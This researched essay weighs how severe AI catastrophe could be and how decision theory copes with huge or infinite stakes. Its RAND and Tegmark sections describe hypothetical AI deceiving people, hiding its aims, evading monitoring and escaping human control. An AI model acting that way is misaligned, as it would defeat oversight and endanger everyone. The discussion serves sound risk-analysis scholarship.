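Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that bottlenecks, or weak links, slow the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The two-task formula shows the asymmetry. When A and B are both 1, output is 1. Multiplying B by 100 raises output to only 1.98, while dividing B by 100 cuts it to about 0.02.

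Real economies are less brittle than the formula implies, because people repair what breaks and find substitutes. In 2021 a shortage of computer chips, some costing only a few dollars, stopped carmakers from building millions of vehicles. Production recovered as chip factories caught up and engineers redesigned parts around the chips they could get. But the chip factories were undamaged, and the people who knew how to run them were still there.

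## How large could the harm be?

The worst outcomes that people fear from AI would be much harder to recover from than a chip shortage, and they differ mainly in how much would survive. They fall into five levels of severity:

1. Mass death: millions or billions of people die, but societies carry on.
2. Collapse of civilisation: government, trade and industry stop working nearly everywhere.
3. Extinction: everyone alive dies.
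4. Loss of the future: the people who would have lived later never exist.
5. Lasting suffering: an enormous number of beings live for a very long time in conditions worse than not existing.

(Legal definitions of catastrophe start much lower, in some cases at a few dozen deaths.)

People have recovered from mass death before. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century, and the population returned to its earlier level within about two hundred years. If a far worse disaster killed 99% of the 8.3 billion people alive today, 83 million would remain, roughly as many as lived on Earth three thousand years ago.

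The harm from a collapse is harder to estimate because much of it would come later, from the failure of systems that people depend on. About half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, so a long failure of chemical plants, power and shipping could kill billions who had survived the original disaster. The long-term harm depends on whether the survivors rebuild. Past collapses are weak evidence about that because they were regional and left working societies elsewhere.

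Human extinction would kill everyone alive, which is a definite number of people. It has been physically possible for as long as people have existed. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some cataclysms in the Earth's past might wipe out humans if they happened today.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. The 99% war would kill 8.2 billion people and extinction would kill only another 83 million, so Parfit's ranking depends on the people who would never be born.

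### Bostrom's 10⁵² lives

The best-known estimate of how many people that could be comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes his figure of 10⁵² human lives, along with his argument that even a minute reduction in existential risk would therefore be enormously valuable, a kind of reasoning that causes trouble for decision theory. The figure comes from a short calculation:

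1. Efficient computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second.
2. Simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds.
3. Stars last five billion years on average, so each could support 5 × 10³⁴ years of life, or 5 × 10³² lives of a hundred years.
4. About 2 × 10¹⁹ stars would then be enough for 10⁵² lives, and Bostrom thinks that spacecraft could reach roughly that many.

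Nearly all of these people would be computer simulations. The estimate therefore assumes that computers can simulate a human mind, that the simulation would be conscious, and that humanity or its successors would want to fill the universe with such minds. Other assumptions give very different totals.

| Assumption | Future lives |
|---|---|
| A billion people live on Earth at any time, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
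| Biological people settle the reachable universe | 10³² |
| Simulated minds settle it, with 10⁴² operations a second per star | 10⁵² |
| Simulated minds settle it, with computers close to Landauer's limit | 10⁵⁸ |

The last row is Bostrom's own later estimate, from *How big is the cosmic endowment*. It is based on building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures most of a star's energy, around every star within reach. At Landauer's limit, a star like the Sun would power about 10⁴⁷ operations a second. This higher efficiency accounts for most of the difference from 10⁵². The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 10⁴², so any estimate of the possible loss depends almost entirely on its assumptions.

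### Why the reachable universe is finite

None of these figures is infinite, because under current physics people could reach only a finite part of the universe, even if space goes on forever. The expansion of space is speeding up, and in the far future, distances between remote galaxies should double roughly every 12 billion years.

Light that leaves Earth today can reach only those galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, and no spacecraft could get further than light. That region is less than 5% of the volume that astronomers can in principle observe. The limit exists because space is expanding. On a map of the galaxies that stretches with space, light crosses a certain distance while space doubles in size, then half that distance during the next doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total stays below a fixed limit however long the light travels.

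A finite region holds a finite amount of matter and energy, which limits how many lives it can support. This limit depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, continuing to act roughly as it does now. Recent galaxy surveys hint that it may be weakening. If it faded completely, the region within reach could keep growing, and the possible loss might be unbounded.

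### Two objections to counting the future

David Thorstad objects that estimates like Bostrom's leave out background risk. Even if humanity survives AI, it will face other dangers in every later century, and it has to survive all of them to fill the universe.

In his simplest model, every century has the same probability r of ending in extinction, so humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r centuries. That is 4 centuries if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1%. Removing this century's risk entirely, without changing the risk in later centuries, would raise the expected number to 1/r, or 5 and 100 centuries in these examples. The gain is exactly one century whatever r is. If every century is equally valuable, eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life, which is a very large amount but far less than 10⁵² lives.

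The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will later fall to almost nothing, perhaps because people will settle too many star systems for any single disaster to destroy. The risk would have to fall very far, because even at a constant one in a million per century, the chance of surviving five billion years, or 50 million centuries, is about 2 in 10²². Settlements many light-years apart might be that safe from most dangers, but they would be less safe from a hostile superintelligence, which could also travel between stars.

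Thorstad's objection lowers the expected number of future lives, but not the largest number that extinction could prevent, since with luck a civilisation might still last for billions of years. So it is a better argument against using 10⁵² as the expected loss from extinction than against the claim that the loss could be that large.

Other philosophers deny that the missing lives are a loss. On their view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. Extinction would still be terrible for the 8.3 billion people it killed, but the fourth level of the scale would add no harm beyond the third.

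This view implies that the suffering a possible child would endure is no reason not to conceive it. But if a couple know that any child they conceive now would live for a year in constant pain, most people think they have a strong reason not to conceive. Some defenders reply that the misery of possible people counts but their happiness does not. That fits many people's intuitions, but the difference is hard to justify. Depending on who is right, the loss of the future is either no loss at all or possibly the largest on the list, and measurement could not settle the question.

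### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some philosophers rank a future full of suffering below extinction, because an empty universe has no happiness but also no suffering. Researchers call the risk of such a future an s-risk. For example, a regime that nobody could overthrow might use AI to oppress people indefinitely, or a civilisation might run vast numbers of conscious simulations without caring how they felt.

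Even if possible happy people don't count morally, the harm could still be enormous if possible miserable people do. The stars that could support 10⁵² good lives could also support 10⁵² bad ones, so the same physics limits the number of both. The harm also depends on how intense suffering can get. Evolution shaped pain in animals as a warning, and an engineered mind might be able to feel far worse pain, or might feel nothing. There is probably a limit to how much a mind of a given size can suffer, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

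Some philosophers go further and hold that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering. In effect, they give such suffering infinite weight, much as Lehmann's patient does with a long life, even though the amount of suffering could be finite.

### RAND's study of extinction

A 2025 study at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to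 or how likely that was.

| Route | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not extinction, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world |
| Engineered pandemics | A plausible route, though isolated communities would be very hard to reach |
| Ordinary climate change | Not extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable |
| Deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases | Could make the whole planet uninhabitable |

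The results show that even mass death can fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be worse than anything in history, but more than 800,000 people would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

The team also concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to meet all four of these conditions: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI that met them, perhaps unintentionally. The original hypothesis therefore did not hold up well, and he concludes that it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone.

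An AI may not need to have extinction as a goal to cause it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which the AI need not intend the catastrophe and only has to be competent enough to carry out plans that end in one. People have driven many species extinct without aiming to, by clearing forests for farmland.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that Vermeer's team looked for a single campaign that would kill everyone, whereas an AI that had permanently taken control from people could spend billions of years on whatever plan it had. This is a fair criticism of the isolated-communities argument, since a village that can hide for ten years probably can't hide for ten thousand. But the objection assumes that the AI has already won permanent control, which is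 the hardest part of the scenario. It also implies that an existential catastrophe could happen before anyone died, because permanently losing control of humanity's future would itself be one.

RAND's list covers only known methods, so it can't rule out ones that nobody has thought of. Its negative results are more useful for deciding where to put defences. Vermeer suggests reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would also help against human attackers.

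### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Scientists have had to decide once before whether a new technology might destroy everything. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the American bomb project. According to Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world*, their colleague Hans Bethe said in 1982 that he hadn't believed it "from the first minute" because Teller's calculations contained unjustified assumptions.

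Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 report, LA-602. It compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast the air cools as hot electrons give off radiation that escapes. A reaction can spread only if heating outpaces cooling at some temperature. Since the physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they assumed the worst, that practically every close collision causes a reaction and that each reaction releases the most energy it can.

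Even then, the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's "only disquieting feature", which is that the ratio of losses to gains falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to such a temperature, and that a further cooling effect, Compton scattering, would stop the reaction anyway.

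The three physicists still thought more work was highly desirable, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report stayed secret until 1973, but Bethe (1946) discussed the question in public and called the concern "very well taken". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood worked out what a runaway reaction would require. A runaway reaction in the oceans, for example, would require twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start it.

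Physics calculations can go wrong. In 1954, the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). An error of that size, a factor of 2.5, is larger than the smallest safety margin in LA-602. But the Bravo prediction was a best guess, whereas LA-602 used pessimistic values for its main uncertainties and still predicted no disaster.

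The probability later attached to the story is much less well supported than the physics. Inside Science traces it to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Later accounts present this limit as a calculated risk, of one in three million in one version and three in 100,000 in another. The largest of these numbers is ninety times the smallest, and LA-602 contains no probability.

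### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to attempt something similar. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three of his students, defines the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a May 2025 Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, Tegmark says companies should calculate this probability rigorously before they build superintelligence. He estimated it at 90%.

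The paper also extends the idea to repeated risks. If p is the probability of losing control on each occasion and τ is the time between occasions, the chance of still being in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). If p is 1% and there is one occasion a year, that chance is about 61% after fifty years. With one occasion a day, it is below 3% after a year. Two laboratories with equally reliable systems could therefore run very different risks, depending on how often they give those systems an opportunity to escape.

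Nobody has produced a calculation for AI as trustworthy as LA-602. The physicists knew what air is made of, and air doesn't behave differently when studied. They also had only one mechanism to examine, whereas AI could do harm in many ways, which depend on how future systems turn out and how governments, companies and criminals use them. *Dimensional Characterization* observes that people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios and risk models, so it is often unclear even which event's probability one would calculate.

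Assuming the worst doesn't help either. LA-602 was convincing because even its most pessimistic assumptions led to a safe answer. If an analyst assumes that an AI is hostile, able to outwit everyone and in control of whatever machines it needs, those assumptions already imply disaster, and the analyst learns nothing about how likely they are.

Tegmark's proposal could still be worth carrying out. A company might measure how often its monitoring catches a model that tries to evade it, and publish the assumptions needed to turn that rate into a risk estimate. Outsiders could then dispute particular inputs. The estimate would cover only loss of control, though, so it would leave out catastrophes that people cause using an obedient AI.

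### What researchers' probabilities rest on

Without a calculation, researchers offer personal estimates, which they often call p(doom). Many gave one in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied by putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. He was speaking for himself and thinks the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He worries that researchers have no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one.

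The same week, Geoffrey Hinton said 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes him as putting the existential threat above 50% in April 2024, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a more recent range of 10% to 20%.

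Other estimates concern different outcomes. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, also from September 2026, Tegmark puts the chance of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%", but only if the race to build superintelligent robots continues completely unrestrained. Paul Christiano gave no percentage but sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Axios' round-up ranges from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It also includes Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome.

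These numbers are hard to compare even when they look alike. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, so someone who says "10% this decade" may be far more worried than someone who says "10% this century".

In the largest recent survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. Only a tenth of the nearly 20,000 invitations got a response, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

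Question wording also affected the answers in that survey. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. These two events are nearly the same, and if wording can move a forecast by 56 years, a few percentage points of extinction risk can't mean much.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that weather forecasts and estimates of aviation risk rest on long records, while AI has never caused an extinction. She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their guesses better than other people's. In a 2022 exercise with 169 experts and skilled forecasters, individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest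 median of any group was 4.75%. She thinks averaging such guesses just produces another baseless number.

She is right that the decimals are meaningless and that nobody has measured these probabilities. But the same argument applies to anyone who is confident that the risk is close to zero. An event can be likely even if it has never happened before, and then the only way to judge how likely it is is to examine the reasons for and against expecting it.

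MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Its argument has four steps: AI will not stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. For illustration, if each step has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Much of the gap between pessimists and moderates could therefore come from fairly ordinary disagreements about each step.

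The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article expect testing and monitoring to catch problems early. They also point out that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, which is close to one of RAND's four requirements. This is a good reason to think the danger is low at present, but robots are steadily making AI less dependent on people.

### The limits at each level

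| Level | What limits the harm | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | The number of people alive | Finite |
| Collapse of civilisation | How long recovery takes, if it happens at all | Unknown bound |
| Extinction | Everyone alive, now 8.3 billion people | Finite but total |
| Loss of the future | The stars within reach and the number of lives they can support | Finite under current physics, but with an unknown bound |
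| Lasting suffering | The same stars, and how intensely a mind can suffer | Unknown bound |

The last two levels would be unbounded only if the reachable universe could keep growing, which is unlikely under current physics. Someone may still hold that extinction or extreme suffering is infinitely bad. This is a value judgement, so showing that the number of people or stars is finite would not refute it.

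## What infinite stakes do to a decision

People who call the stakes of AI infinite usually want to influence a decision, such as whether a company should build a certain system or how much a government should spend on safety. The standard tool for such decisions is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, a project with a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Halving the chance of failure raises this to 70, so the extra safety is worth up to 30.

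People usually give two arguments for choosing by expected value. The first, as Tarsney explains, is that over a long series of independent gambles, always taking the option with the highest expected value will almost certainly do better than any other rule. Casinos make money this way, but the argument relies on repetition, and extinction could happen only once. The second is that anyone with consistent preferences already chooses as if to maximise the expected value of something. This covers one-off gambles, but not people like Lehmann's patient, who gives a long life infinite value and so has no break-even chance. Neither argument clearly supports multiplying a probability by infinity.

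### The wager, the game and the mugging

Pascal's wager is the oldest example of the problem. Suppose that believing in God means giving up 50 units of earthly pleasure and that heaven is infinitely good. If the chance that God exists is one in a thousand, the expected value of believing is 0.001 × ∞ − 50, which is infinite, and it is still infinite if the chance is one in a billion. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that even a one in a million chance of coming to believe has the same infinite expected value as believing.

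The same arithmetic undermines the case for AI safety, although calling extinction infinitely bad is meant to make safety urgent. If extinction is infinitely bad, a laboratory that cuts its risk of causing it from 10% to 0.1% has not reduced the expected loss, which is infinite either way.

The St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738, has an infinite expected value even though every prize is finite. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The nth prize is 2ⁿ and its chance is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds 1 to the expected value. Judged by expected value, a player should pay any price for a ticket, although half of all games pay only 2 and about one in 500 pays more than 1,000. The expected value is infinite only if the bank can pay any prize.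 If the most it can pay is 2³⁰, or about a billion, the expected value is only 31.

Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom described in 2009, involves only finite stakes. A stranger asks for £10 and promises to return tomorrow with a benefit worth 10¹⁵ pounds to you. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. The expected benefit is £1,000, so paying him has a higher expected value than refusing. If you think he is even less likely to be honest, he can promise more.

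Estimates of how many people could live in the future can work like the mugger's promise. With Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives, a project with one chance in 10³⁰ of saving that future is worth 10²² lives in expectation, far more than the number of people alive today. Tarsney thinks a rational person may back such a project, but may also choose to do good that is more certain instead.

He proposes a different rule, called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of success, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Between a sure gain of 10 and an even chance of 30 or nothing, neither dominates, because the sure gain gives a better chance of reaching 10 and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching 30. But suppose you care about the total good in the world and are uncertain, by millions of units, how much there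 is apart from your choice. If that uncertainty is great enough, the gamble gives you a slightly better chance of reaching any total, because its average gain is larger.

A long shot doesn't benefit in the same way. One chance in 10³⁰ of an enormous prize can improve your chance of reaching a given total by at most one in 10³⁰, and for ordinary totals the sure gain of 10 improves it by more. Tarsney's rule therefore gives the same answer as expected value for most everyday risks but lets people refuse the mugger. It doesn't require refusal, so two people who follow it could still disagree about how much to spend on a very unlikely danger.

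### When success and failure are both infinite

Assuming unlimited power for both good and bad ends creates a worse problem than Pascal's. Suppose success with superintelligence is worth plus infinity and failure minus infinity. Suppose also that a careful project has a 1% chance of failure and a reckless one 99%.

| Project | Chance of failure | Expected value if the stakes are ±1,000 | Expected value if the stakes are ±∞ |
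|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 980 | Undefined |
| Reckless | 99% | −980 | Undefined |

The last column is undefined because ∞ − ∞ has no fixed answer. If you subtract 1 + 1 + 1 + … from 1 + 1 + 1 + … by pairing off the terms from the start, nothing is left, but if you first set aside five terms from the sum you are subtracting from, 5 is left. Someone who takes both infinities literally therefore cannot use expected value to justify choosing the careful project, or to compare either project with building nothing.

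Most people would still see that the careful project is better, because it has the same two possible outcomes and a greater chance of the good one. Stochastic dominance gives this answer too, since it depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, not on their size. But it doesn't help us decide whether to build at all. Compared with the careful project, building nothing makes both the worst and the best outcomes less likely, so neither option dominates. To choose between them, you have to know how good success is compared with how bad failure is, and calling both "infinite" leaves that out.

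### Sandberg and Manheim's finite limit

The most direct way out is to deny that anything at stake is infinite. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that words like "limitless" can only be hyperbole when people use them about the value of a decision. Their argument has three steps:

1. Our decisions can affect only the part of the universe within reach, which is finite under current physics.
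2. That region can hold only a finite amount of information, about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits by one estimate, so there are only finitely many ways it could turn out.
3. Value matters to a decision only when someone compares outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

The limits are easier to picture for economic growth. Growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply the world economy by 10⁸⁶⁰. Light needs about that long to cross the Milky Way, so people could not have spread beyond the galaxy and its neighbourhood. Even if they turned all of the galaxy's mass into workers who each somehow produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year, average growth over the period would be only about 0.3% a year. The territory within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually outruns that.

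The third step has an obvious gap, because one of the finitely many steps might itself be infinitely large. For example, someone might refuse to give up a banana for any number of blueberries. Sandberg and Manheim answer that the Milky Way contains enough mass for only about 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries. If this person values a banana at slightly more than all of them together, they will make the same choices between definite amounts of fruit as if a banana were worth infinitely many blueberries.

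Gambles are harder to handle this way. A person who values the banana infinitely would swap a blueberry for a one-in-10⁵⁰ chance of a banana, while a person who values it at 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries would not. To resolve this difference, Sandberg and Manheim argue that some probabilities are too small to matter. They imagine Robert, who turns down a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Even if he later found evidence that favoured his having won by 10⁵⁰ to one, he would still have to put his chance of having won at only about one in 10⁵⁰. They say the chance shouldn't affect what he does now if nothing he could observe would convince him that he had won.

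This limit still allows extremely small probabilities. It is roughly one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, and that number is about e raised to the power 10¹²³. Values large enough to matter at such probabilities are finite, but far larger than even 10⁵² lives. The argument therefore removes the infinities but does almost nothing to resolve Pascal's mugging.

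### What if the physics is wrong?

The main objection to Sandberg and Manheim is that current physics may be mistaken. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an undiscovered law gives people access to infinite energy, and this would have infinite value, the expected value is 0.001 × ∞, which is still infinite. One in a thousand is hardly a Pascalian probability, given how often physicists have replaced their theories.

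Sandberg and Manheim accept that they can't refute this, but reply that new theories have usually tightened the limits on what can happen. Einstein's physics, for example, set a speed limit that Newton's lacked. Infinite value would also require several independent parts of current theory to be wrong at once. Faster-than-light travel alone would create paradoxes of cause and effect, and settling space endlessly would require both a change in how space expands and matter that never decays.

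They also point out that an infinity matters only if our choices affect it. After the last stars burn out, random fluctuations might produce brief conscious brains forever. Even if infinitely many appeared, nobody today could choose which ones appear or how they feel, so these brains give no reason to prefer one AI policy to another.

Sandberg and Manheim's most important reply is that a decision maker may refuse to let a small chance of new physics outweigh everything else. People have good reasons to follow expected value when they can repeat a gamble or hedge it with another, but nobody can do either with the question of which physical laws are true. This reply is reasonable, but it no longer depends on value being finite. Someone willing to set expected value aside here could have ignored the infinity from the start, without any physics. Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion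 that any chance they are wrong brings the infinity back for someone who keeps to expected value.

### Ord's arithmetic for infinite values

Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps infinite values but changes the arithmetic used on them. Ordinary calculations have only one positive infinity, so doubling it or adding 1 to it makes no difference. The paper replaces it with the hyperreal numbers, a system that mathematicians developed in the 20th century to make sense of infinitely small quantities. This system contains many different infinite numbers, which obey most of the usual rules of arithmetic.

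To value an endless stream of benefits, Ord writes down the running total after each year. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents a number he calls omega (ω), which he uses as a unit for measuring other infinities.

| Benefit each year, forever | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, … | ω − 1 |

One stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Losing a good year from an endless future now counts as a loss, and a 50% chance of ω is worth ω/2. In Pascal's wager, a one in a million chance of heaven is worth a millionth of heaven, as most people would expect.

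The method also fixes the comparison between the two AI projects. If success is worth ω and failure −ω, the careful project is worth 0.99ω − 0.01ω = 0.98ω, and the reckless one is worth −0.98ω. But if failure is 100 times as bad as success is good, the careful project is worth 0.99ω − ω = −0.01ω, and it would be better to build nothing. So with infinite stakes, as with finite ones, a decision maker has to estimate the probabilities and relative sizes of the two outcomes.

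Infinite values can also differ enormously in size. Prizes of up to N in the St Petersburg game add about log₂ N to its expected value, so Ord values the whole game at about log₂ ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could live forever on a finite store of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Its waking years would never end, but they would become so sparse that Ord values them at around log ω.

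Ord himself describes several weaknesses in the method. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … alternate between positive and negative, and whether the sum counts as positive depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. A St Petersburg ticket is worth more than any finite sum, yet every game pays a finite prize, so anyone who swapped a guaranteed infinite value for a ticket would be certain to regret it. Ord also has no principled reason for choosing ω as the unit.

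The method is also still fanatical, meaning that any ordinary chance of an infinite gain, however small, outweighs every finite good. Ord replies that very large finite stakes cause much the same trouble, as the mugger shows, so changing how we treat infinity may not solve the problem. Economists and philosophers have often adopted bounded utility, or given future welfare less weight, partly to avoid infinities. Ord concludes that this is a poor reason to change how we value finite things if there is a workable way to compare infinities.

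### A universe that is already infinite

Many cosmologists think space may go on forever, in which case it probably contains infinitely many inhabited planets. The total value of the universe could then already be infinite, and neither preventing human extinction nor saving a child from drowning would change it. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, avoid this conclusion by adding up the differences between two outcomes instead of comparing their totals.

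In their example, each column is a place or a person, and the numbers give the value there.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 forever |
| Outcome B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 forever |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 forever |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. A similar rule for uncertain outcomes compares the probabilities of each level of value at each location. Anything a choice doesn't predictably affect drops out of the sum, so if people can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, they can reason as if that part were all there is.

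Tarsney and Wilkinson think this is nearly our situation, but they can't rule out exceptions. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. Reducing the risk of extinction this century would therefore slightly raise the chance that infinitely many beings come to exist. If all of them would have good lives, the rule still works, and a 51% chance of their existing is better than a 50% chance.

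Adding up the differences between options fails if infinitely many people would have good lives and infinitely many would have bad ones. The differences then form a series like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose sum depends on the order in which you add the terms. Tarsney and Wilkinson think it plausible that such options can't be compared. This problem could affect the choices that matter most for the long-term future, including choices about extinction.

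A better rule won't remove every difficulty, because some attractive principles contradict each other in infinite worlds. Suppose a world has one person for every whole number, positive and negative, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone gains one unit, everyone is better off, so the new world should be better. But it still has exactly one person at each level of welfare, so if it doesn't matter who is at which level, the two worlds should be equally good. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that most proposals keep the first principle and give up the second. Other results show that a complete ranking of infinite worlds can't be written down if it meets some modest conditions.

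They still prefer to extend ordinary reasoning to infinite worlds rather than abandon it. One alternative they consider is ignoring very small probabilities. That would remove most of the exotic cases, but it needs a cut-off, and a risk just above the cut-off would then be treated very differently from one just below it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected losses can become infinite without new physics or an infinite universe. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how this could happen with climate change. It happens when the probabilities of worse and worse disasters fall too slowly to offset the growing losses, a pattern called a fat tail.

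Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units of welfare, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000 and so on. Each disaster is ten times worse than the one before and a tenth as likely, so each adds 10 to the expected loss, and the total has no limit. This is the St Petersburg game with losses in place of prizes. If each disaster were a hundredth as likely as the one before, they would add 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and the total would be about 11.

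Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance fattens the tail of a probability distribution. If a quantity follows a bell curve whose average and spread you know exactly, the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If you have to estimate the average and spread from only four observations, the standard calculation gives about one in 100, because the true spread may be much wider than your estimate. More data would lower that chance, but there are few past climate catastrophes to learn from and no past cases of superintelligence.

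The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that this "dismal theorem" holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. He agreed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down where the theorem does hold.

The condition on risk aversion matters most for extinction. An infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and welfare that can fall without limit. Economists often use a formula in which welfare falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. But if the worst possible outcome has a finite value, such as zero for being dead, the expected loss can't exceed the difference between today's welfare and that value, however fat the tail is.

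Weitzman didn't think his case depended on a literal infinity, and in a later article (Weitzman 2011) he says he is far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to his formal version of them. Those ideas still hold if losses are capped. With fat tails, most of the expected loss may come from rare disasters, so an analyst who leaves them out could badly underestimate the danger. In the example above, if losses stopped at ten million, the five possible disasters would have a combined expected loss of 50, but someone who counted only the most likely one would get 10.

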